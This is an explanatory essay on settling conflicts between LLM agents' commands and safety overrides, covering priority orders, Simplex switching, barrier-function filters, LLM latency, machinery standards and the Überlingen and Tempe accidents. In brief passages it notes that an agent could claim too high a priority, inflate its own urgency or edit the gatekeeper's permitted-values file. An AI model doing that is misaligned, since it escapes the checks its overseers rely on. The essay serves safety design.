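A robot arm that is about to finish a job may deserve priority over one that has barely started, whichever arm it is. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, rank commands in this way. Each arm's LLM chooses an action and reports it, along with the objects and places it needs, to a central program. If two actions need the same place, the program compares their priorities

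*ρ* = (*d*, −*r*, −*k*).

*d* is 1 if the action puts an object at its final destination and 0 if it only passes the object along. *r* is the number of steps remaining after the action, and *k* is the arm's fixed number. The program compares *d* first, then *r* only if the *d* values are equal, and *k* only if the *r* values are also equal.

Suppose three arms want to put cubes on the same panel.

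| Arm | Action | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red cube, two steps left afterwards | (0, −2, −1) |
| 2 | Green cube, one step left afterwards | (0, −1, −2) |
| 3 | Blue cube, at its destination | (1, 0, −3) |

Arm 3 wins because its cube has arrived, even though it would lose any tie. Without arm 3, arm 2 would win. The arms start moving before the decision arrives, so the program sends the losers a short instruction to stop and choose again. Because the program compares one component at a time, a difference in arm numbers can't outweigh progress on the task, as it could if the program added the components together.

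In simulation, the system completed about as many tasks as LLM-controlled arms that negotiated in natural language, with less than a seventieth of the communication. That comparison covers the whole system, including a learned policy for when arms should report, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the priority rule. The rule also depends on honest and complete reports. Yang and colleagues note that a weak LLM may leave out an object or place that its action needs, and the program can't resolve conflicts over anything missing from the reports.

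### Ties, starvation and trivial commands

A priority order needs a separate rule for ties. The arm number settles every tie between robot arms, but S5-SHB Agent's formula doesn't determine which agent wins when two have equal priority. If the program uses Python's built-in *max* function, it will pick the tied agent that comes first in the list, and the list order may depend on which command arrived first.

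In BACnet, two sources tie when they use the same slot. Suppose Energy and Climate share slot 12. Energy writes 20%, then Climate writes 50%, and the device keeps only the 50%. When Climate writes Null, the slot becomes empty, and Energy's 20% doesn't come back. Energy could also clear Climate's command by mistake. If all the household agents shared one slot, the last command would win again.

Low-ranked sources can also *starve*, meaning they never get a turn. If Health asks for 80% in every cycle while anybody is home, Climate never controls the fan during that time, however humid the house becomes. In Chen and colleagues' simulated doorway, a fixed ranking slightly outperformed random tickets, so starvation did little harm on average, but an average doesn't show whether the same agents kept losing.

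The robot arms are partly protected because every permitted action brings an object closer to its destination, so the winners eventually run out of objects to move and the remaining arm gets its turn. Health's work never finishes in this way. Computer schedulers commonly address this problem with *ageing*, which raises a source's rank while it waits. If Climate gained 0.01 for every lost cycle, it would overtake Health after 41 cycles, or about 14 minutes. The order would then no longer be fixed, and an engineer would need to know the recent history to predict a winner.

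A high-ranked source can also win with a trivial command. Suppose a power cut leaves the house with its last 10% of battery. Energy asks for the fan to stop, and Health asks for it to run at 55% because the air is slightly stale. Health wins because it ranks higher, although its reason is much weaker. Ranking commands instead of sources could solve this, but then somebody has to measure how important each command is. The robot arms can count the remaining steps, but a house has no common unit for stale air and battery charge. If the agents rated their own urgency, each LLM might rate its own commands highly.

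In BACnet, the sender includes the priority number in its command, so it could claim a higher priority than it should have. Access controls can limit which numbers it may use. In Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, a user's privileges determine which levels they can command or release. For the building experiments in *Quiver* (2016), the university's facilities department gave the researchers one fixed level. A fixed level would also suit an LLM agent, provided the system enforces it outside the prompt.

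The order itself can also be wrong. Honeywell's *301C User Manual*, for a gas-monitoring controller, ranks all 16 BACnet priorities above the controller's own gas events. Suppose the controller runs an exhaust fan in a garage, and an Energy agent switches the fan off without giving a priority number. The command goes into slot 16, the lowest in BACnet, but it still outranks the controller's response to gas, so the fan would stay off even if the controller detected gas.

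### Ranks that residents can change

Some systems let people change the order after installation. An older ROS arbiter, ROS's *yocs_cmd_vel_mux*, can reload its priorities while the robot is running. In S5-SHB Agent, residents move two sliders. The one for security and privacy has a value *s* between 0 and 1, and it sets

Security = 0.6 + 0.4*s* and Privacy = 0.9 − 0.4*s*.

At the default of *s* = 0.5, Security has priority 0.8. It passes Health (0.9) above *s* = 0.75, passes Arbitration (0.95) above *s* = 0.875 and equals Safety (1.0) at *s* = 1. Rangila and colleagues nevertheless write that Safety and Arbitration stay above all adjustable agents at every slider position, although they also write that Security can equal Safety. They calculated the priorities for 441 combinations of the two sliders, in steps of 0.05, and Security is above Arbitration in 63 of them.

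The tie with Safety doesn't affect conflicts between the two agents, because the safety override ignores priority numbers. The front door still unlocks during a fire at *s* = 1. If the override had relied on the highest number, the slider could have made the result depend on the order of a list. Exceeding Arbitration's priority number probably matters little as well, since that agent settles conflicts rather than competing in them.

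Residents could notice the change that puts Security above Health. Suppose somebody has collapsed, and Health sends a command to unlock the front door for the paramedics while Security sends one to lock it. There is no fire or gas, so Safety sends no command. If the fixed ranking decides, the door unlocks at the default slider setting but locks at *s* = 0.8, where Security's priority is 0.92. A resident who moved the slider to keep burglars out, or to accept more cameras, may not have intended this. The slider can also affect the record score and the LLM arbiter, since both use the priorities, but its effect on the LLM is hard to predict.

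The sliders interact, although Rangila and colleagues find no cross-coupling because each slider changes the numbers of only two agents. The winner depends on the difference between the agents' numbers, and the energy-saving slider moves Energy between 0.5 and 0.7. If residents choose maximum privacy and maximum energy saving, Security falls to 0.6 and Energy rises to 0.7. Under the fixed ranking, Energy could then switch off a porch light despite Security's command to keep it on.

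For the same reason, locking Safety's priority at 1.0, as the system does, doesn't prevent other agents' priorities from reaching 1.0 too. Capping Security at 0.89 would keep it below Health, Arbitration and Safety at every setting, while still letting residents move it above or below Privacy.

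## How an unconditional safety override works

When an unconditional safety override acts, it overrules all other commands, whatever the reasons for them. It doesn't compare ranks, as a fixed priority order does. But it still acts only under certain conditions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists many of these conditions for Auto GCAS, a system that pulls F-16 fighter jets out of dives. For example, Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling.

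Engineers use the word "override" for several mechanisms that work differently.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What the device then does |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged source | A particular sender issues a command | Whatever that sender requested |
| Triggered response | A reading crosses a limit | Something fixed in advance, such as running a fan at full speed |
| Stop control | A person presses a button | Stops, and stays stopped |
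| Safety filter | A command would lead to danger | The closest safe alternative to the command |

In the example house, the Safety agent is a privileged source, and the Emergency Scanner provides triggered responses. A stop control works only if somebody is there to press it and stopping is safe. It wouldn't help with the front door, because stopping the lock's motor leaves the bolt wherever it is at that moment.

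A safety filter is the override that interferes least with an agent's command. If the Energy agent sets the fan to 20% when air quality requires at least 40%, the filter runs it at 40%, while a triggered response might run it at 100%. The front door has no intermediate setting, so a filter can only accept a command or reverse it.

### The Simplex architecture

A triggered response can come too late. The *Simplex architecture* prevents this by basing the trigger on what the response can still achieve. An untrusted controller does the normal work and can be as complicated as its designers like, so it could be an LLM. A trusted controller does something simple that engineers can verify, such as braking, and a decision module switches between the two. According to *S3A* (2012), a paper that extends the design to protect against attacks, engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers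 and aircraft electronics.

In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the following steps repeat many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state the device would be in at the next check if it carried out the command.
3. The module tests whether the trusted controller could still keep the device safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

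In the third step, the next state must be harmless and must also leave a controller able to prevent later harm. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

To state the condition formally, let *A* be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints, such as all those in which the car hasn't hit the wall. The designer needs a smaller set *S* inside *A* that the device never leaves under the trusted controller *k*:

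if *x*(0) ∈ *S* and *k* is in control, then *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ 0.

The states in *S* are *recoverable*. If *F*(*x*, *u*) is the predicted next state after command *u* in state *x*, the decision module applies

*u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *S*, and *k*(*x*) otherwise.

A device that starts in *S* stays there, because at every check either the prediction has shown that the next state is in *S* or the trusted controller keeps the device in *S*. This holds for any untrusted controller, so engineers can replace one LLM with another without repeating the proof. However, the proof is about a model of the device, and it assumes that the predictions are accurate and that nothing goes wrong between two checks.

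Suppose an LLM agent drives a cart towards a wall. The cart has speed *v*, is *d* metres from the wall and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2 × 2), or *v*²/4, so *S* contains the states in which *d* ≥ *v*²/4. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the cart is moving at 2 m/s.

| Distance now | Proposed command | Predicted distance and speed | Stopping distance | Decision |
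|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.095 m, 2.1 m/s | 1.103 m | Brake |
| 1.3 m | Hold speed | 1.1 m, 2 m/s | 1 m | Accept |
| 1.1 m | Hold speed | 0.9 m, 2 m/s | 1 m | Brake |

Braking from 1.1 m stops the cart 10 cm from the wall. If the module had waited until 0.9 m, when the cart was no longer recoverable, the cart would have hit the wall at 0.63 m/s even with its brakes fully on.

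Designers can also avoid predicting the effect of each command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common technique of shrinking *S* by a margin and switching as soon as the current state lies outside the smaller set. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and how long a timestep lasts, and it has to cover the worst command the untrusted controller might send. The cart loses 0.2 m of spare distance per step if it holds its speed, but about 0.31 m if it accelerates at 1 m/s², so a margin of 0.2 m would be too small.

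For more complicated machines, there may be no known formula for *S*. The decision module can then simulate the trusted controller from the predicted state and check that the simulated path stays in *A* and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. Auto GCAS makes a similar projection. On the F-16, its trusted manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g, and it acts when the manoeuvre's projected path would come too close to the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

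The trusted controller doesn't have to be reliable if a separate program uses simulation to check each recovery path it proposes. If the controller fails to find a new safe path, the device follows the last one that passed. An LLM could propose the recovery paths, provided that the checker and the stored path don't depend on the LLM.

The designer also has to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. A *latched* override stays active until a separate release condition is met, while an unlatched one ends as soon as the danger test passes. An unlatched override would brake the cart for 0.5 seconds from 1.1 m, let it coast for 0.1 seconds because coasting has become safe again, and then brake it to a stop right at the wall. Repeated switching like this, known as *chatter*, can wear out actuators.

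### Barrier-function filters

A safety filter adjusts the command gradually instead of switching to full braking. Many filters use a *control barrier function* *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it for systems of the form *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *ẋ* is the rate of change of the state. In every state, at least one permitted command *u* must satisfy

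*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)),

where *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. The closer the device gets to the boundary, the more slowly *h* may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

If an agent requests *u*<sub>des</sub>, the filter solves an optimisation problem at each update:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² over the permitted *u*, subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

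This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve quickly, although it takes more computation than a simple switch.

In one dimension, the solution is short enough to work out by hand. Suppose the agent directly sets the cart's speed *u*, and *d* is now the distance to a line painted 20 cm in front of the wall. The safe set is *d* ≥ 0, so *h* = *d*. The distance shrinks at the cart's speed, so *ḣ* = −*u*. With *α*(*h*) = *γh*, the constraint becomes *u* ≤ *γd*, and the filter outputs

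*u* = min(*u*<sub>des</sub>, *γd*).

Let *γ* be 1 per second and the requested speed 2 m/s. At 3 m from the line, the filter leaves the request unchanged. At 1 m it reduces the speed to 1 m/s, and at 0.5 m to 0.5 m/s, so the cart gets ever closer to the line without crossing it. If the cart skids 10 cm past the line, the filter makes it reverse at 0.1 m/s. Ames and colleagues prove that barrier functions in general keep the device in the safe set and bring it back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

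The value of *γ* has to match the brakes, because the cart decelerates at *γu* while the filter is slowing it. With *γ* = 1 and a speed of 2 m/s, the deceleration is 2 m/s², the brakes' maximum. With *γ* = 2, the cart could keep its full speed until 1 m from the line, but it would then have to brake at 4 m/s². The one-dimensional model leaves out this limit because it assumes the speed can change instantly.

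A more realistic model takes acceleration as the command. The function *h* = *d* no longer works, because its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't include acceleration. The designer can instead use *h* = *d* − *v*²/4, which is the cart's spare distance in the Simplex example.

Even a well-chosen constraint can conflict with another constraint or with the limits of the actuators. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the quadratic program may then have no solution, and derive tests that identify in advance where solutions exist. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, because the filter otherwise has no command to send.

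The filter makes the smallest change it can at each moment, but it may not interfere least over a whole trip. Starting 2 m from the line at 2 m/s, the filtered cart takes 3 seconds to get within 10 cm of it. The Simplex switch would let the cart hold its speed for half a second, then stop it at the line after a total of 1.5 seconds. The filter is gentler on the cargo, but it starts interfering earlier.

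Researchers disagree on whether switching or filtering runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that filters avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a drawback of filters and describes Simplex as preferable for real-time systems with little computing power. An engineer would have to test both methods on a particular machine to find out which runs more smoothly there.

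### How long an override can wait

The calculations so far ignore the time an override takes to respond. If the cart travels at speed *v* for *τ* seconds before it starts braking at rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 2 m/s, braking alone takes 1 m. The table adds three response times. The second is the median time that Rangila and colleagues measured for an LLM call by their Safety agent, and the third is the length of one cycle in their system. The last column gives the highest safe speed for a cart that can detect obstacles only 2 m ahead.

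| Response time | Travelled before braking | Total distance at 2 m/s | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (fixed check) | 0.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.6 m/s |
| 0.743 s (LLM call) | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 20 s (full cycle) | 40 m | 41 m | 0.1 m/s |

The middle row understates the LLM's response time because it uses the median, and half of all calls take longer. A safety calculation needs the longest possible response time, and a call over the internet may never return. Faster models reduce the typical delay but don't guarantee that a call will return.

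Delay is also a problem when an override is supposed to act as late as possible. To find out when Auto GCAS should intervene, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should act no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, because pilots would consider anything earlier a nuisance. A 743-millisecond call would use up about half of this margin, and HearthNet's calls, which take one to five seconds each, would use up most or all of it.

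An override can therefore wait for a language model only if the danger takes longer to develop than the longest wait the system allows, and something simpler acts if no answer arrives in that time. A room at 19 °C that loses 1 °C per hour takes three hours to reach 16 °C, so a language model has enough time to decide whether to turn the heating on. The cart's override can't wait for a model, and the front door's override shouldn't wait for one once there is clearly smoke in the house.

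A model can still help in fast situations by acting before the fixed check has to. If it detects a child playing near the cart's route, it can slow the cart down early. The model may also trigger braking, but the fixed check should be able to apply the brakes whatever the model outputs.

### Rules for emergency stops and control positions

Standards and laws already settle some conflicts between commands to industrial machines. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to override all other functions in every operating mode. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must stay in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may work on the stopped operations before that. The reset itself must not restart the machine.

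If the cart followed these rules, it wouldn't move after somebody pressed the button, even if an agent sent "go" every 20 seconds. The Safety agent's override, by contrast, lasts only one cycle.

Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing a fire, and it can't replace other safeguards. Depending on the risk, the stop is either category 0, which cuts the power at once, or category 1, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt. The cart would need category 1 if its brakes ran on electricity. Since the definition requires a human action, a stop command from an LLM agent isn't an emergency stop in this sense, however urgent.

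ISO published the current edition in October 2015 and began a periodic review of it in October 2025. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, adopted on 14 June 2023, is binding law for the machines it covers and is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

Under the regulation, stop controls have priority over start controls. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops, so a person at any position can still stop the machine. This arrangement is closer to HearthNet's leases than to a ranking. The rule was written for human operators, and it isn't clear whether an AI agent would count as a control position, but the same arrangement would suit several agents sharing a robot.

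Other provisions apply more directly to AI. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules, including while the machine is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. An LLM agent therefore couldn't be allowed to raise the cart's speed limit when deliveries were running late if that made the cart dangerous. For software-based safety systems in such machines, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety decisions and store it for a year. A lost network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping.

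These rules don't apply to much of the example house. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. It doesn't exclude electrically operated furniture, so it can apply to a motorised bed but not to an ordinary household fan.

### Checking a language model's commands

In *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) tested a fixed check on LLM commands in a voice-controlled home. The LLM turns a spoken request into a structured update, such as a new temperature for the heating. Before the update reaches a device, a program called the gatekeeper compares it with a list of the home's devices, their attributes and their permitted values. For example, the heating accepts 14 to 35 °C in steps of half a degree, and the front door can be locked or unlocked. The gatekeeper blocks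 anything that isn't on the list and can let the rest of the update through.

For the test, Hewitt played 390 recorded requests through a laptop's loudspeakers and used small lights in place of the appliances. With the larger of two models, a compressed 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the gatekeeper intervened in 35 cases.

| Reason for blocking | Cases |
|---|---|
| Option the device doesn't have, such as locking a window that only opens and closes | 16 |
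| Invented attribute, such as a pause setting on a speaker | 12 |
| Value out of range, such as 95 for the air conditioning | 5 |
| Invented device | 2 |

That is about 9% of the requests. The results table gives 9.23%, which would be 36 cases. The gatekeeper blocked slightly fewer, 7.69%, with a model half the size. Hewitt suggests that larger models may not make fewer errors of this kind. The larger model may also have been blocked more often because it proposed updates for more of the requests, 81% compared with 74% for the smaller one.

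Most of the blocked updates were impossible rather than dangerous. Blocking them keeps the software's record of the home accurate, but a command to a device that doesn't exist can't hurt anybody. Hewitt writes that the gatekeeper guarantees that no unsafe command runs, which is true only if "unsafe" means "not on the list". The gatekeeper doesn't read a smoke sensor, so it would let an agent lock the front door during a fire. In a separate test without the gatekeeper, the larger model responded to one request by switching on the security camera, locking the front door and unlocking the garage, with the explanation that this would guard the home. Each setting is valid for its device, so checking the values individually would not catch the mistake.

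Even with the gatekeeper in place, the system carried out only 82% of the requests correctly with the larger model. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024, but they wouldn't give the gatekeeper any more information about the house.

Hewitt proposes adding rules about combinations, for instance to stop the system from disabling security at night. Another proposal is to move out-of-range values to the nearest permitted one, as a safety filter would. This is risky because the request for 95 would become 35 °C, and the air conditioner would switch to its hottest setting. Rejecting the command and asking the resident would be safer. A barrier-function filter avoids this mistake only if its safe set reflects what is dangerous in the current situation, which a list of valid settings doesn't do.

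Checking commands one at a time also misses conflicts between devices. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of automated telephone and data networks, describes such conflicts through shared resources and adds that a later change can invalidate an earlier approval. In a house, two agents might each switch on a 2-kilowatt heater on the same circuit, which can supply only 3 kilowatts, and a gatekeeper would have to add up the loads to detect the conflict.

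Updating a device took 2.71 seconds on average after the end of a spoken request, including a one-second pause to make sure the speaker had finished. That delay is fine for lamps, but the cart would travel 5.4 m in that time. Unlike Simplex, the gatekeeper has no trusted controller that takes over when it blocks a command. The device stays as it was, which is fine for a lamp that is off but not for a cart that is already moving.

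### What an override depends on

An override works only if its trigger is correct, the device can reach a safe state in time, and whatever disables the normal controller doesn't also disable the override.

An override with a faulty trigger can be worse than no override. If an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the parts it relies on and stays inactive if one has failed. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest watching for components that stop sending regular signals and for readings outside a plausible range. These checks prevent some wrong interventions, but they leave the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

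The safe state depends on the machine. The cart can stop, and so can a drone that is able to land, but an aeroplane needs to keep moving, so its safe state might be circling at a safe height. The front door has no position that is safe in every situation, so somebody has to decide which danger the override should prevent before an engineer can define the set *S*.

Whether the cart can stop in time depends on the condition of the machine as well as the speed of the computer. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking to 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop instead of 1 m. A decision module that still assumes 2 m/s² will brake too late, even if it responds instantly. Designers can assume the lowest expected braking rate, but this makes the cart slower on dry floors.

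Independence is easy to lose when all the software runs on one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the decision module run in every control cycle, so it fails if an operating system crash stops either one. One remedy, described in *S3A*, is to move both to a separate chip. To detect intrusions, the *S3A* design monitors the main computer's behaviour as well as the physical machine.

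A separate chip doesn't help if it uses the same distance sensor as the LLM agent and the lens is dirty, or if the agent can change the override's settings. Hewitt's gatekeeper reads its permitted values from a file, so an agent with access to that file could permit itself any setting the device can physically reach.

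## Safety overrides that misfire, are switched off or contradict each other

### Two safeguards with opposite orders

A safety override can settle a conflict only if no other source of commands has equal authority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, while TCAS, the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system, had issued a command to climb. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

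*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), gives the timing of events to the second. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet and were about ten nautical miles apart at the first warning.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 ft | |
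| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent; crew complies |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

A copilot with no official duties on the flight twice pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the captain trusted the controller. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The seven seconds between the two orders therefore probably decided which one the crew followed, much as network delay decides whether a lock with no arbiter ends up locked or unlocked.

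The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source, the aircraft would probably have stayed apart. The Tupolev descended 1,110 feet before the collision, so it would have passed more than 1,000 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had instead climbed at the 1,500 feet per minute that TCAS required, after the five seconds allowed for a reaction, it would have gained about 775 feet by the crossing point and passed nearly 1,900 feet above the descending Boeing.

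The crews had no single rule to follow. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The controller didn't know about the TCAS orders. No automatic link transmitted them to the ground, his radar didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision, and he missed the crew's report while dealing with a third aircraft.

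TCAS could also have reversed its orders, telling the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb. But a reversal required, among other conditions, that the aircraft told to climb already be more than 100 feet above the other. The two were descending at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so TCAS did not reverse its orders. The conditions existed to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

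On 1 October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, require pilots to follow TCAS orders whatever a controller says before, during or after them, unless doing so is too dangerous. In 2004, it also recommended sending TCAS orders to controllers automatically. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that TCAS orders outrank everything, including the controller's instructions, except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground.

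Notifying the source whose command is overridden would also help in the example house. The Security agent can relock the front door after the Emergency Scanner unlocks it, partly because the agent isn't notified that the unlocking was deliberate.

### An override switched off to avoid a conflict

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but engineers had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system took over, so that the car's two safety systems would not conflict.

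The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons why Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled while Uber's automated driving system controlled the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might have misinterpreted the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

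The missing priority rule was a known type of problem. *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), draft guidance from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), listed choosing between conflicting commands to an actuator as one of four basic considerations for digital control rooms. In the Volvo, both commands would have been to brake, and could have differed only in how hard and when.

Uber's system didn't fully replace the one it switched off. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the software couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to hold back the brakes for one second because Uber was concerned about extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second, the system was supposed to verify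 the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. The operator had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds.

With 0.2 seconds left, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design allowed full braking only if that would prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. In the Simplex architecture, by contrast, the trusted controller has to take over while it can still prevent the harm.

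Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough. Uber limited the braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left.

Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results look optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and according to the NTSB, Volvo's system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave a car travelling at 43 mph still doing 15 mph.

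The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies gave the brake module a rule that sets priority according to the circumstances. These changes solved both problems that had led to Volvo's emergency braking being switched off, so it could stay on while Uber's system drove.

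### When both commands are for safety

Under a simpler rule, the brake module would pass on the harder braking command, whichever system sent it. This rule ranks the states of the device instead of the systems sending commands, and it works as long as one state is nearly always safer. Braking is usually safer, although a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

The front door has no such state. The override can settle the dispute in the example house only because the designers put fire under Safety and burglary under Security. If one Safety agent handled both, or if the house had separate fire-safety and intruder-safety agents, both commands would be safety commands, and "safety wins" would not rank one above the other.

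The same problem can arise within the Emergency Scanner. Suppose it responds to carbon monoxide by running the fan at full speed to clear the gas, and to smoke by stopping the fan to avoid feeding a fire with fresh air. A smouldering fire gives off both smoke and carbon monoxide, so it could trigger both responses.

Ranking the hazards in advance, as aviation does, settles such cases. The ranking may have to differ between devices. For the fan, smoke could outrank carbon monoxide, while the door could unlock for either. The scanner has four alarms, so a designer has to consider at most six pairs for each device. The ranking within some pairs also depends on how severe each danger is. At the scanner's threshold of 1,000 parts per million, natural gas makes up 0.1% of the air, far below the roughly 5% at which it can ignite, so smoke should come first. At 40,000 parts per million, or 4%, the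 choice is harder, particularly because the fan's motor could produce a spark.

A fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong, for example if a burglar sets off the smoke alarm to open the door. Rangila and colleagues argue that simultaneous emergencies, such as smoke and a power surge, need contextual judgement that fixed conditions can't provide. But their override acts before the LLM arbiter, so any judgement about competing dangers has to happen in the call that produces the Safety agent's command.

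Sometimes changing the device removes most of the conflict. If a door's lock always opens from the inside with a handle, residents can escape whichever agent's command prevails, and the door can stay locked from the outside. Firefighters may still need it unlocked to get in.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a house has *r* = 0.01 dangerous fires a year, or one per century, and a smoke sensor detects a share *s* = 0.9 of them. The system reads the sensor every 10 seconds, which makes *n* = 3.16 million readings a year, and a share *f* of one in a million is falsely high. The share of alarms that are real is then

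*rs*/(*rs* + *nf*) = 0.009/(0.009 + 3.16) ≈ 0.3%.

The override would unlock the front door for no reason about three times a year, or about 350 times for every fire it detects. It would still do more good than harm if unlocking the door during a real fire prevented more than 350 times the harm that a false unlocking causes. But over ten years, about nine in ten such households would have no dangerous fire and about 32 needless unlockings, so many residents would understandably disconnect the sensor.

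Engineers also make overrides slower or less likely to act, to prevent needless manoeuvres. Uber's one-second wait and the conditions for a TCAS reversal both had this purpose, and in each accident they held back an action that might have helped. After the Tempe crash, Uber gradually removed the wait and reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

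Tests of S5-SHB Agent give a rough idea of how often an LLM with override power might act without cause. With no faults injected, the Safety agent made 27 decisions in 120 cycles (40 minutes at the normal pace), or about 40 an hour. Some of them may have been harmless, such as switching on a light. In the sessions with faults, it made 50 decisions. If it would have made 27 of those anyway, a little under half were responses to faults. Each ten-minute session also had seven faults. In a house where emergencies are years apart, almost none of the agent's commands would be responses to real ones.

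Voting among sensors can reduce false alarms. The next table uses the same illustrative numbers over a century and assumes the sensors miss fires independently of one another. In the last column, 10% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects all the sensors at once, such as burnt toast.

| Override acts if smoke is detected by | Fires detected | False alarms, all independent | False alarms, 10% shared |
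|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 90% | 316 | 316 |
| Either of two | 99% | 631 | 600 |
| Both of two | 81% | under 0.001 | 32 |
| Two of three | 97% | under 0.001 | 32 |

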